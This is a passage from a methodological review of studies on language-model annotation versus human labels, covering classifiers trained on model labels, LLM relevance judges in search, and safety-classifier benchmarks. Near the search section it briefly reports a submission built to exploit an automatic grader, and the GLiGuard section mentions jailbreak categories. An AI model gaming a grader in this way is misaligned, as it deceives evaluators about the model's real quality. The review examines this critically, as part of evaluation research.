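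The other method gave the model several prompts with different worked examples and replaced the label wherever the model's answers varied. It recovered 68% of the lost accuracy on product listings, 84% on manifestos and 73% on tweets. It also restored most of the stability on product listings and manifestos, but not on tweets.

Adding gold labels to any texts, uncertain or not, would have produced some of this gain. Lu and Smith don't report how many labels the second method replaced or compare it with replacing the same number at random. Pangakis and Wolken also used varying answers to identify texts, but they dropped those texts instead of relabelling them and saw no gain. The two results suggest that inconsistent answers are useful mainly for choosing which texts people should label.

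### Hostile comments on German TikTok

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) used stronger labelling models and newly collected text, whose labels the models were unlikely to have memorised. They gathered comments from the TikTok accounts of six German political parties and trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants. The main difficulty was separating hostility towards people from criticism of immigration policy.

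A language model picked out 25,974 comments about immigration, and six crowd workers labelled 5,000 of them. The researchers set aside 1,200 of these for evaluation. Three or six workers had labelled each one, and the majority vote served as the reference label. The other 3,800, with one worker's label each, became the human training set. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-122B labelled all 25,974 comments, which left 24,774 for training after the evaluation comments were removed. The classifiers were four small BERT-type language models, each trained ten times from different random starting points. The table gives their average macro-F1 on the human test labels.

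| Training labels | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 human | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |
| 3,800 from Qwen3.5 | 0.708 | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.692 |
| 24,774 from Qwen3.5 | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 |

Model labels matched or beat human labels in 11 of the 16 comparisons, counting differences under half a point as ties. With 3,800 training labels from each source, three classifiers did about as well with GPT-5.2's labels as with human ones, and ModernGBERT did better with GPT-5.2's. When trained on all of GPT-5.2's labels, three classifiers scored 2.4 to 4.5 points higher than when trained on human labels. Those GPT-5.2 labels cost $28, compared with $316 for the human training labels. Classifiers trained on Qwen3.5's labels did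 worse than those trained on the same number of human labels, but about as well when they were trained on all of Qwen3.5's labels.

The german-bert classifier scored higher when trained on human labels, and adding more of GPT-5.2's labels lowered its score. One failed run could explain this. A classifier that marks every comment as harmless would have a macro-F1 of about 0.44 on this test set. If one of the ten runs ended that way, the other nine averaged about 0.75, slightly above the score with human labels. Hakimi and colleagues report a wide spread of scores for classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels, which is consistent with this explanation, but only the individual scores could confirm it.

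The balance of errors differed from that in Pangakis and Wolken's study, where GPT-4's labels produced many false alarms. Classifiers trained on human labels wrongly flagged 2.1 comments for every hostile comment they missed. The ratio was almost the same for classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels but rose to 3.2 for those trained on Qwen3.5's, so the tendency to over-flag depends on the labelling model.

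### Splitting the question in two

In an early trial, Hakimi and colleagues asked ten crowd workers directly whether each comment was anti-immigrant. The workers hardly agreed, with a kappa of 0.175. The researchers then asked new workers to decide first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. The new workers agreed more, with an alpha between 0.43 and 0.49, but they had also passed a qualification test, which may explain part of the improvement.

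Asking two questions instead of one also helped with GPT-5.2. In the 5,000 comments labelled by people, the human labellers marked 23% as hostile, while GPT-5.2 marked 40% when asked one question and 28% when asked two. With 3,800 training labels, asking two questions raised the classifiers' macro-F1 by 2 to 5 points.

Hakimi and colleagues argue that the single question let the model flag any comment that combined words about immigration with a negative tone. But the two prompts also defined hostility differently. The single-question prompt counted opposition to immigration policies as anti-immigrant, whereas the second of the two questions in the other prompt asked only how the comment portrayed immigrants. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the narrower definition. The researchers could have separated the two causes by testing a single question with the narrower definition.

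With all 24,774 labels from the single-question prompt, three of the four classifiers still beat their human-trained versions, by 1.4 to 2.5 points. The paper nevertheless concludes that model labels have an advantage at scale only with the split question.

A model's rate of hostile labels can move closer to people's even as the model agrees with people on fewer comments, so comparing only the rates can be misleading. For 38 comments about Islam, the split question lowered the share that GPT-5.2 labeled hostile from 87% to 63%, close to the 66% that people labeled hostile. But the share on which GPT-5.2 and people agreed fell from 68% to 50%.

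### Border control

With every prompt, every model still marked more comments about border control as hostile than people did. People marked 33% of these 51 comments as hostile, while the models marked 78% to 96%. Many of the comments that GPT-5.2 flagged were angry at politicians rather than immigrants, such as one asking who had caused the situation in 2015.

The guidelines may be partly responsible, because they list demands for stricter borders among the signs of a negative portrayal. A model that flags such a demand may be following the guidelines more literally than people do. People also found these comments hard to label. On the 13 that several workers labelled, agreement was close to chance (alpha = 0.06).

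The classifiers reproduced this pattern. Border control made up about 1% of the test set, but its share of false alarms was four to five times as large for classifiers trained on model labels and 2.4 times as large for those trained on human labels. Removing the topic from the test set changed macro-F1 by at most 0.004, because it contained only about 11 comments. A serious labelling problem in a small topic can therefore barely change the overall score, which would matter to someone using the classifier to study the debate about borders.

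### One worker against several

The human training labels in this experiment were lower quality than the human test labels. Each training comment was labeled by one worker, while each test comment was labeled by a majority vote of at least three. The workers also applied different standards. The strictest worker marked 37% of comments as hostile, and the most lenient marked about half that share. Of the comments about welfare and economic competition, the strictest worker marked 65% as hostile, and no other worker marked more than 33%.

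Pairs of workers agreed on 80% of the evaluation comments. If all workers make errors independently and equally often, a single worker's label is wrong about 11% of the time and a majority vote of three is wrong about 4% of the time. One worker would then match the majority of three others on about 86% of comments. GPT-5.2 matched the majority on 84%, and Qwen3.5 on 80%. By this rough estimate, GPT-5.2's labels were about as good as a single worker's, and Qwen3.5's were somewhat worse. The classifiers trained on equal numbers of labels ranked in the same order. Workers' errors probably cluster on hard comments, however, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

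The experiment is a fair test for a team that can afford only one worker per comment, which is a common situation. It doesn't show that GPT-5.2 labels better than several people voting. Having three workers vote on each training comment might have produced better classifiers, but would have cost about three times as much.

The test labels look reasonably sound. An expert who labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the workers' answers agreed with the majority on 88%. The result also held when Hakimi and colleagues scored the classifiers against soft labels, which don't force each comment into one class. The same three classifiers did better when trained on GPT-5.2's labels.

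### Confident errors

A classifier gives a probability with each answer, which developers often treat as a measure of confidence. Hakimi and colleagues measured the share of each classifier's errors that had a confidence above 0.90. Across classifiers, this share ranged from 2% to 14% when the training labels came from people, 11% to 30% when they came from GPT-5.2, and 21% to 39% when they came from Qwen3.5.

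This affects teams that send uncertain comments to human moderators. If the moderators review every comment classified with a confidence of 0.90 or less, they would see at least 86% of the classifier's errors when it is trained on human labels, but could see as few as 61% when it is trained on Qwen3.5's labels.

Consistent labels may explain the higher confidence. If six workers with different standards label similar comments, the training data contain both answers, and the classifier learns to give moderate probabilities. A single language model labels similar comments the same way more often. But the classifiers trained on model labels had 6.5 times as many examples, and longer training can also raise confidence. Training both kinds of classifier on 3,800 labels each would help separate the two causes.

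High confidence is a different problem from the instability that Lu and Smith found, because a classifier can be very confident in each run and still give different answers from one run to the next. Researchers can detect instability without gold labels by retraining the classifier, but to find confident errors they have to check labels that the classifier assigned with high confidence.

### A classifier that outscored its annotators

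A classifier can outscore the model that labelled its training data. Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, found an example in detecting media bias, or slanted wording, in news sentences. Three older open models, Zephyr 7B, OpenChat 3.5 and Llama 2 13B, labelled tens of thousands of sentences by majority vote. The researchers trained one RoBERTa classifier on about 34,000 of these sentences and compared it with another trained on about 3,000 expert-labelled sentences from the BABE dataset.

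They scored the results by the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement between two sets of yes-or-no labels that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On BABE's test sentences, the three models scored between 0.57 and 0.61, and their majority vote scored 0.64. The classifier trained on their votes scored 0.66, and the one trained on human labels scored 0.68. The classifier trained on the votes clearly beat each of the three models alone, but its 0.02 lead over the majority vote is small for a single training run tested on 1,000 sentences.

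The human-trained classifier had an advantage on BABE because its training and test sentences came from the same dataset. On BASIL, a different collection of news sentences, the classifier trained on model labels scored higher instead, at 0.205 compared with 0.174 for the one trained on human labels. Both scores are poor, partly because Horych and colleagues counted another kind of bias in BASIL as "not biased".

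The two classifiers also responded differently to small changes in a sentence. When the researchers inserted loaded words such as "shockingly" into neutral sentences, the classifier trained on model labels correctly changed its answer to "biased" 66% of the time, compared with 41% for the classifier trained on human labels. When they replaced one minority group with another, which shouldn't affect the answer, the model-trained classifier kept its answer in 85% of cases, compared with 90% for the human-trained one. The first result suggests that the model-trained classifier relied more on individual strong words, which may be why it found more of the biased sentences in BABE but also wrongly flagged more of the unbiased ones.

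The training sentences differed as well as the labels, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the labels alone. Human labels also influenced the models' labels, because the researchers used BABE to choose the three models and took the examples in their prompts from it.

### Why the results differ

*LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) contrasts usefully with the TikTok study because its human labels were unusually clean. Two cybersecurity experts labelled 2,000 tweets by whether they described a specific threat, and the researchers discarded the 103 on which the experts disagreed. They then trained four classifiers on 1,497 of the remaining tweets and, separately, on 11,451 others labelled by Llama-3.3-70B. All four performed better when trained on the human labels. The table compares this result with the others, showing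 how scores changed, in points out of 100, when model labels replaced human labels in training.

| Study | Labelling model | Source of the human or gold training labels | Change with equal numbers of labels | Change with more model labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangakis and Wolken | GPT-4 | Crowd workers, assistants or experts | −3.9 (median F1, BERT) | not tested |
| Lu and Smith | Qwen2.5 3B and 7B | Shops, reviewers, experts or crowd workers | −37.5 to −0.5 (macro-F1) | not tested |
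| Horych and colleagues | Vote of three small models | Experts | −4.0 (Matthews coefficient, BABE) | −1.6 |
| Kurniawan and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Two experts who agreed | −3.3 to −2.9 (F1) | −2.3 to −1.1 |
| Hakimi and colleagues | Qwen3.5-122B | One crowd worker | −3.3 to −0.2 (macro-F1) | −1.1 to +2.2 |
| Hakimi and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | One crowd worker | −0.4 to +3.4 (macro-F1) | −2.2 to +4.5 |

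The clearest evidence that the labelling model matters comes from two studies that used the same source of party manifestos. With GPT-4's labels, BERT's average F1 over the past, present and future was about 3 points lower than with the experts' labels. With labels from Qwen2.5, RoBERTa lost 19 or 37 points of macro-F1, depending on the size of the Qwen model. The prompts and classifiers also differed, but they are unlikely to explain so large a difference. Lu and Smith's results give good reason for caution about small labelling models, but they are weak evidence about large ones.

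A capable model can still produce poor training labels if its prompt describes a different concept from the one the human annotators used. Kurniawan and colleagues gave Llama one definition of a relevant tweet and tested it on three datasets. Its F1 was 0.92 on their own tweets, which the definition fit well, and 0.72 on an older dataset whose annotators seem to have also counted less specific threats. Lu and Smith's prompt named the classes "hate speech" and "offensive language" without defining them, although distinguishing the two is the hardest part of that task. Hakimi and colleagues gave the models the same guidelines the workers used. Some of the difference between the studies may therefore come from the instructions rather than the models' ability.

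Extra model labels usually help, but only up to a point. With 7.6 times as many of Llama's labels, Kurniawan and colleagues narrowed the gap from about 3 points to between 1.1 and 2.3. This fits the error formula discussed earlier, in which more labels cannot remove the labelling model's own distance from the target. Three of the four classifiers did worse when trained on the human labels plus the 11,451 model labels than on the human labels alone, probably because the model's labels outnumbered the experts' and outweighed them where the two disagreed.

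In the accounting benchmark *IFRS Compliance Verification*, model labels also outnumbered human ones. Training on human labels gave better results on regulations that had appeared in the training data, while training on model labels gave better results on new ones. But the test covered only 25 new regulations, and the margins of error overlapped.

**Noise in the human labels.** Model labels look better when the human labels they replace are worse. As training data, they did worse than labels on which two experts had agreed and about as well as labels from single crowd workers. The most favourable result for model labels came from Philippov and colleagues, who used recent models to relabel SemCor, an established human-labelled corpus of word senses. They retrained three existing classifiers, otherwise unchanged, on the new labels, and F1 rose by several points on test sets that they had not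 relabelled. This is strong evidence that a good model can improve on an older human training set. None of these studies directly tested how much human noise matters by keeping the texts and the classifier fixed and comparing labels from one worker, a vote of three and a language model.

A classifier has an advantage when its training and test labels come from the same source. In most of these studies, people labelled the test data, so only the human-trained classifier had this advantage. The reversal between BABE and BASIL is consistent with the advantage disappearing on a dataset that neither classifier was trained on. The advantage also means that a small loss on human test labels, such as the 1 to 2 points on cybersecurity tweets, may partly reflect differences in how people and models label rather than more mistakes.

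## Experiments that change the source of the test labels

A search engine can get different scores for the same results depending on whether a person or a language model grades them. That difference is a test-label gap. Researchers have measured it best in search, where they have long compared dozens of systems on one shared set of graded documents. A gap does little harm if it changes every system's score by the same amount, because the better system still scores higher. These experiments therefore compare the order of the systems as well as their scores.

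### How researchers score a search engine

A relevance judgement is a label for how well a document answers a search query, for example 0 if the document has nothing to do with the query and 3 if it answers the query fully. Assessors cannot grade millions of documents for every query, so they usually grade only those that several search engines ranked near the top.

The most common score is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. It adds up the grades of the results and counts each one less the further down the list it appears:

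DCG = Σ gradeᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

where i is the position of the result. NDCG divides this sum by the highest value that any order of the documents could reach, so a perfect ranking scores 1. NDCG@10 counts only the first ten results.

Suppose a language model and a person grade the same four documents.

| Document | Model's grade | Person's grade |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
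| D | 0 | 2 |

A search engine that sorts documents by the model's grades returns A, B, C, D and has an NDCG of 1 on those grades. On the person's grades, its DCG is 1/1 + 3/1.585 + 0/2 + 2/2.322 = 3.75 and the best possible DCG is 4.76, so its NDCG is 0.79. A search engine that returns the person's ideal order, B, D, A, C, scores 1 on the person's grades but 0.83 on the model's. If the model's grades are the test labels, no system can get credit for judging relevance better than the model does.

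### Search engines that use their own grader

UMBRELA is an open-source program that prompts a language model to grade documents, using a method similar to one Microsoft developed for Bing. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a search engine uses UMBRELA to sort its results and researchers then use UMBRELA to score the engine. They took the 60 best submissions to a 2024 track of TREC, an annual evaluation campaign for search systems. Both people and UMBRELA had graded documents for that track.

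They compared the two orderings of the systems by Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, it is

τ = 1 − 2d

where d is the share of pairs of systems that the two graders put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the original submissions tau was 0.84, which means that people and UMBRELA disagreed about which system was better in 8% of pairs.

Dietz and colleagues then re-sorted each system's results by UMBRELA's grades, using the original order to break ties. Twelve of the re-ranked systems scored above 0.95 on UMBRELA's labels but between 0.68 and 0.72 on human labels. Tau fell to 0.63 for all 60 systems and to 0.44 for the top 20, the group that researchers most want to tell apart. At 0.44, the two sets of labels rank 28% of pairs of systems in opposite orders.

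Sorting by UMBRELA's grades generally raised the systems' scores on human labels too, so the systems did improve. A developer has good reason to build a model's judgements into a search engine, but can't then use the same judgements to measure the improvement.

The simulation is an extreme case, since every system received the same labels that were later used to score it. Re-ranking also made the systems more alike, and any imperfect grader will reverse more pairs when the systems are close together, so part of the fall in tau may be unrelated to circularity. Scoring the re-ranked systems with an unrelated model would help separate the two causes. The problem also occurs in practice. One of the original submissions had a model-based grader built in and scored 0.81 on UMBRELA's labels and 0.63 on people's. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) describes a submission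 that was built to exploit the automatic grader and came fifth on UMBRELA's labels and 28th on human ones.

### Do model judges favour model-based search?

Balog and colleagues asked whether a language model favours search engines that use other language models. They took 97 queries from two earlier TREC collections, used BM25, a keyword-matching method, to find 100 documents for each, and had several language models re-rank them. They also built "oracle" rankings by sorting the documents by their human labels, and made worse versions by swapping good results with bad ones. Four versions of Google's Gemini then graded the documents. The smallest version's labels agreed with people's about as much as chance would predict (kappa near zero). The table gives NDCG@10 for some of the rankings of the 2019 queries.

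| How the results were ranked | On human labels | On Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5, a model trained for ranking | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Oracle, sorted by human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Oracle with the best and worst results swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |

Both oracle rankings score higher than both model-based ones on human labels, but lower than both on Gemini's labels. Balog and colleagues call this a clear and substantial bias towards model-based rankers.

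The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because human labels determined the oracle's order. This gives the oracle the same unfair advantage on human labels that the re-ranked systems had on UMBRELA's. Any other grader, including a second team of people, would probably score it lower. BM25 offers a fairer comparison because it uses neither a language model nor the human labels. The Gemini-based ranker leads BM25 by 0.241 on human labels and by 0.235 on Gemini's. Gemini graded everything more generously without increasing the ranker's lead, though scores so close to 1 leave less room for a lead to grow.

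There is better evidence that Gemini's labels favour rankers built on Gemini models. On the 2020 queries, a ranker based on Gemini 1.5 Flash scored slightly lower on people's labels than one that used the same method with the older model FLAN-UL2 (0.699 against 0.718), and the difference was not statistically significant. On Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels, the Gemini-based ranker scored higher (0.933 against 0.917), and the difference was significant. The effect is small and comes from one pair of systems, but it would change which system a researcher reported as better.

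Balog and colleagues found no sign that Gemini gives higher grades to text written by a model. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash to rewrite the documents and Gemini 1.5 Pro to grade the new versions. The oracle's score went from 0.883 to 0.868 on the 2019 queries and from 0.818 to 0.825 on the 2020 queries, and neither change was significant.

### A legal search engine and four ways to score it

In *NORMASTCU*, Fernandes, de Castro and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a specialised Portuguese-language collection of rules issued by Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts. Four of the court's auditors graded 812 pairs of queries and documents from 0 to 2, and the researchers used the rounded average as the reference. DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and the Brazilian model Sabiazinho-4 graded the same pairs, each with two prompts. The researchers then ranked 15 search systems using each set of labels.

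They used four scores, which were precision at 10, recall at 10, mean reciprocal rank and NDCG@10. Precision at 10 is the share of the first ten results that are relevant. Recall at 10 is the share of all relevant documents that appear among the first ten results. Mean reciprocal rank depends only on the first relevant result, which gets 1 point if it is ranked first, 1/2 if second and 1/3 if third. The table gives Kendall's tau between each annotator's ranking of the systems and the reference ranking. Rankings with a tau of at least 0.9 are commonly treated as equivalent.

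| Labels from | Precision at 10 | Recall at 10 | NDCG@10 | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.84–0.85 | 0.81–0.85 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.83–0.85 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.83 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.94 |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 0.79–0.87 | 0.77–0.84 | 0.87–0.92 | 0.94 |
| One auditor alone | 0.67–0.90 | 0.16–0.92 | 0.54–0.94 | 0.77–0.92 |

Fernandes and colleagues conclude that model labels are usable with NDCG and reciprocal rank but not with precision or recall. The results for GPT-5 mini and Sabiazinho-4 fit this conclusion well. The DeepSeek results fit it less well, since with one prompt, DeepSeek's labels gave a tau between 0.81 and 0.84 on all four scores.

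Much of the pattern probably arises because the models mark too many documents as relevant. In the reference labels, 299 of the 812 documents are at least partly relevant, but GPT-5 mini marked 597 that way with its simpler prompt. Precision and recall count a partly relevant document as a full success, so the extra labels add many false successes. NDCG gives such a document only half the credit of a fully relevant one. With only 46 queries, precision and recall are also unstable whoever supplies the labels.

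A lenient grader can still rank systems correctly if it is equally lenient towards all of them. DeepSeek's grades with the simpler prompt averaged 0.08 above the auditors' and GPT-5 mini's averaged 0.47 above, yet GPT-5 mini reproduced the order of the systems more accurately on NDCG and reciprocal rank. A researcher who chose the model whose average grade was closest to the auditors' would therefore have ranked the systems less accurately on those two measures.

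Individual auditors often did worse than the models, even though each auditor's grades formed part of the reference. But the two who did worst had skipped 87 and 99 documents, which particularly affects recall. Eight of the 15 systems were versions of BM25, and the rest used embeddings, which compare texts by numerical representations of their meaning. None of the 15 used the three judges' grades to sort its results. The study therefore supports the more reassuring part of Dietz and colleagues' result, that a model can rank systems about as people do when those systems don't rely on its judgements.

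### Label collapse in Bengali comments

Changing the test labels can affect a classifier's accuracy and macro-F1 very differently. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label over 58,000 Bengali social media comments by topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm. The guidelines called for "Other", "Neutral" or "No" in unclear cases. People then labelled 500 of the comments using the same guidelines. The table shows how often each annotator used some of the labels on those 500.

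| Label | People | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: other | 291 | 169 | 427 | 390 | 441 |
| Sentiment: neutral | 316 | 173 | 446 | 460 | 470 |
| Hateful | 46 | 26 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Sarcastic | 35 | 33 | 12 | 2 | 7 |

Pramanik and colleagues call this "label collapse" because the models give most comments one of a few default labels. They report that the models missed about 80% of the hateful comments on average. The true figure must be at least 70%, since people marked 46 comments as hateful and the models marked an average of 14.

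Claude used "Other" and "Neutral" much less often than people did and called 231 comments negative, compared with people's 90, so the counts do not support the claim that all four models collapse in the same way. The instructions may partly explain the collapse in the other three. The models received the same guidelines as people, plus a request to prioritise neutral labels where appropriate. Pramanik and colleagues attribute the collapse to the instructions, but they didn't check this by testing a prompt without the default rule.

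They then scored classifiers on the 500 comments twice, once against Claude's labels and once against people's. They first report that the classifiers performed worse on human labels, particularly in accuracy, but then report higher accuracy on human labels for topic and sentiment. The results are as follows.

| Task | Classifier | Accuracy, Claude's labels | Accuracy, human labels | Macro-F1, Claude's labels | Macro-F1, human labels |
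|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38% | 54% | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Topic | RemBERT | 39% | 58% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Sentiment | Mistral Nemo | 43% | 59% | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment | IndicBERT | 50% | 63% | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Sentiment | BanglaBERT | 52% | 63% | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Hatefulness | BanglaBERT | 94% | 93% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Sarcasm | BanglaBERT | 97% | 94% | 0.49 | 0.48 |

On topic and sentiment, switching to human labels raised accuracy by at least 11 points. Macro-F1 hardly changed, except that BanglaBERT's fell 6 points on sentiment. On hatefulness and sarcasm, accuracy fell slightly for most classifiers and macro-F1 stayed almost the same.

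RemBERT seems to label the topic of nearly every comment "Other", and IndicBERT and BanglaBERT seem to label the sentiment of nearly every comment "Neutral". A program that always gave those answers would get exactly the same scores on the human labels, with an accuracy of 58% (291/500) and a macro-F1 of 0.09 on topic, and 63% and 0.26 on sentiment. These classifiers match people more often than they match Claude because people used the default labels more, so their higher accuracy doesn't mean that they had learned to judge comments as people do.

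If IndicBERT always answered "Neutral", its accuracy on Claude's labels should be 173/500, or 35%, but Pramanik and colleagues report 50%. The two scores may come from different comments or different versions of the classifier, so the exact size of the gap is doubtful. RemBERT's results suggest that the label source wasn't the main problem. Its macro-F1 on topics was 0.73 in the study's main benchmark, where models supplied the labels, but 0.09 here on both Claude's labels and people's, so a change from model labels to human ones can't explain the fall.

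### When each classifier marks its own work

Many studies train one classifier on human labels and another on model labels, then test each on labels from its own source. They compare HH with MM in the grid introduced earlier and leave out the two cells that mix the sources. Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025), in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, did this for patterns of biased thinking, such as assuming that one failed interview means never finding a job. Their 2,530 texts came from people asking therapists for advice. Annotators had found the task very hard, and when two of them labelled the same text, they agreed only about a third of the time.

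Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label each text five times and kept the labels that appeared in at least four runs. They trained MentalRoBERTa, a small language model, on each set of labels. The table gives the model's F1, weighted by how common each class is, for GPT-4's more consistent setting. They also corrected the scores for chance, using the formula for kappa with F1 in place of agreement.

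| Task | F1, GPT-4's labels | F1, human labels | Corrected, GPT-4's labels | Corrected, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any distortion? | 0.838 | 0.768 | 0.571 | 0.515 |
| Which is the main one? | 0.559 | 0.384 | 0.438 | 0.257 |
| Which ones are present? | 0.575 | 0.311 | 0.348 | 0.138 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's more consistent labels give a clearer training signal and help the classifier generalise. They may be right, but their experiment can't show this because the test labels changed along with the training labels.

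A high score on labels from the classifier's own source shows that the labels are easy to predict, which may be because they are accurate or because they follow a simple rule that has little to do with the task. If an annotator marked a comment as hostile whenever it was longer than 100 characters, the labels would be worthless but perfectly consistent, and a classifier trained on them would score close to 100% on new comments labelled by the same rule. The correction for chance wouldn't reveal the problem, because it adjusts for how common each label is, and the classifier would predict these labels far better than chance.

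The low scores on human labels are also ambiguous, because random errors in test labels make any classifier look worse than it is. The annotators agreed so rarely that the human-trained classifier may be better than its score suggests.

The selection of texts also favoured GPT-4. When GPT-4 labelled a text inconsistently, Sharma and colleagues removed it from all the datasets, including the human one. They argue that any resulting bias is the same for every label source, but people may have found different texts hard to label consistently. The researchers removed only 6% of the texts with the setting in the table, but a quarter with the least consistent setting.

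The missing comparison would be simple to run, because every remaining text has both kinds of label. If the classifier trained on GPT-4's labels also did better on the human test labels, the case for using GPT-4 as an annotator would be much stronger. On texts where the labels differed, three experts were about evenly split between the two sources, so their check didn't show which source was better.

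### Safety classifiers on synthetic and human-labelled tests

*Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) tested three classifiers that companies use to block harmful requests and replies. They were OpenAI's moderation service, Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. On GPT HateCheck, a set of hateful and harmless texts that a GPT model was instructed to write, OpenAI's service and Llama Guard had an average macro-F1 of 0.92. On a large collection of texts that people had labelled, they scored 0.77 and 0.74. Machlovi and colleagues conclude that the classifiers are overfitted to model-written text and miss the implicit hostility in real conversations.

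The texts changed as well as the labels, so the drop is not a test-label gap. Results on the original HateCheck help narrow down the cause. It has a similar design, with short texts that each test one kind of case, but researchers wrote it. OpenAI's service scored 0.80 on it and Llama Guard 0.84. Much of their advantage on GPT HateCheck therefore disappears when people write the same kind of test, which fits the earlier finding that text written by models contains stronger clues to its label. The rest may reflect the difference between tidy examples and real comments.

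Some of the human labels are also questionable. Machlovi and colleagues combined ten datasets with different categories and converted every label to "safe" or "unsafe". One of the "unsafe" texts is a tweet about having eaten yellow snow as a child. OpenAI's service and Llama Guard both marked it as safe, which counted as an error for each.

The researchers trained their own classifier, SafePhi, on most of this collection. It scored 0.89 on the held-out part, well above the others. On OLID, a dataset of offensive tweets outside the collection, it scored 0.52, compared with 0.73 for OpenAI's service. People labelled both the collection and OLID, so a classifier can have an advantage on data from the source it was trained on even if no model supplied any labels. Human labels from two projects may differ from each other as much as human labels differ from model labels.

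The makeup of the collection helps explain this advantage. All 48,823 texts from one dataset are labelled safe, and 98% of the texts from another are labelled unsafe. A program that identified each text's dataset and gave that dataset's most common label, without judging whether the text is harmful, would have a macro-F1 of about 0.81 on the training texts. That is higher than any of the three existing classifiers scored on the held-back part.

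### Where the labels for a safety classifier come from

Even in one training set, the labels for whether an example is safe and for what kind of harm it involves can come from different annotators. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on WildGuardTrain, a dataset of requests to language models and the models' replies. They first had GPT-4.1 label the unsafe examples for 14 kinds of harm and 11 kinds of jailbreak, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. They warn readers to treat these two tasks as weakly supervised because a model produced the labels.

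They also write that the main benchmarks are independent of GPT-4.1's labels, since those benchmarks only require deciding whether a text is harmful. The answer keys are independent of those labels, but GLiGuard's score is not, because a rule changes its verdict to "unsafe" if it predicts any kind of harm, and it learned to make those predictions from GPT-4.1. The model-made labels can appear to help or hurt depending on the test set. The rule raised F1 by 4.3 points on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of clear-cut safety tests, and lowered it by 4.0 on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which contains more borderline cases.

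Similar differences appear between classifiers. GLiGuard scored 87.5 on the requests in WildGuardTest, the test set that accompanies its training data, and 69.0 on OpenAI's dataset. WildGuard, a larger classifier, scored 88.9 and 72.1. ShieldGemma did better on OpenAI's dataset, scoring 80.5 there and 54.3 on WildGuardTest. This pattern could arise because training and test labels share a source, but it could also arise because the datasets define harm differently or contain different kinds of request.

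The meaning of GLiGuard's score of 87.5 depends on who labelled the training and test halves of the WildGuard data. If a model labelled the training half and people labelled the test half, the score measures how well a classifier trained on a model's labels predicts human judgements. If one source labelled both, the score has the same weakness as those in the cognitive distortion study. Benchmark tables for safety classifiers already list each classifier's size, and would be much easier to interpret if they also listed the source of each dataset's labels.

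### Human labels with a model's help

Human labels become more like model labels when people see a model's answer before giving their own. Dietz and colleagues cite several experiments in which people shown a model's answer tended to adopt it, even when it was demonstrably wrong. They call this the "rubber-stamp effect" and expect it to get worse as annotators tire. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found that crowd workers also tended to adopt a model's answers on subjective labelling tasks. Language models then scored higher when tested on those workers' labels than on labels that people had assigned alone.

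Fernandes and colleagues describe JurisTCU, an earlier legal search collection of Brazilian decisions, for which a language model graded the documents and an expert reviewed the grades. The expert agreed with every grade. In their own collection, where four experts worked independently, pairs of experts reached a weighted kappa of only 0.55 to 0.73. The two collections have different documents and queries, but complete agreement is hard to believe on a task where experts disagree this much. JurisTCU's creators suggested that reviewers tend to accept a suggested grade unless it is obviously wrong.

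A simple calculation shows how this affects a test set. Suppose that annotators copy the model's suggestion on a random share q of texts and judge the rest independently. A classifier's score on the resulting labels is then

q × (score on model labels) + (1 − q) × (score on human labels)

Suppose a classifier scores 90% on a model's labels and 80% on independent human labels. If annotators see the model's suggestions and copy 30% of them, the classifier will score 83% on the annotators' labels, and the gap between its two scores will shrink from 10 points to 7. The model that made the suggestions gains more, because it always matches its own copied answers. If it agrees with independent people on 80% of texts, it will seem to agree with these annotators on 86%.

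Dietz and colleagues suggest planting errors among the model's suggested labels and rewarding annotators who find them. An annotator who accepts most of the planted errors is probably accepting the model's real errors too. Researchers can also collect independent labels for a random sample of texts and compare them with the assisted ones.

Planted errors won't expose crowd workers who secretly paste the texts into a chatbot, because those workers get their suggestions from the chatbot instead. The dataset would still record their labels as human, and the calculation above would apply, but nobody would know q. A researcher could compare their labels with some collected under supervision, but this loses some of the savings that made crowd work attractive.

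## Audits that check both sources against a third standard

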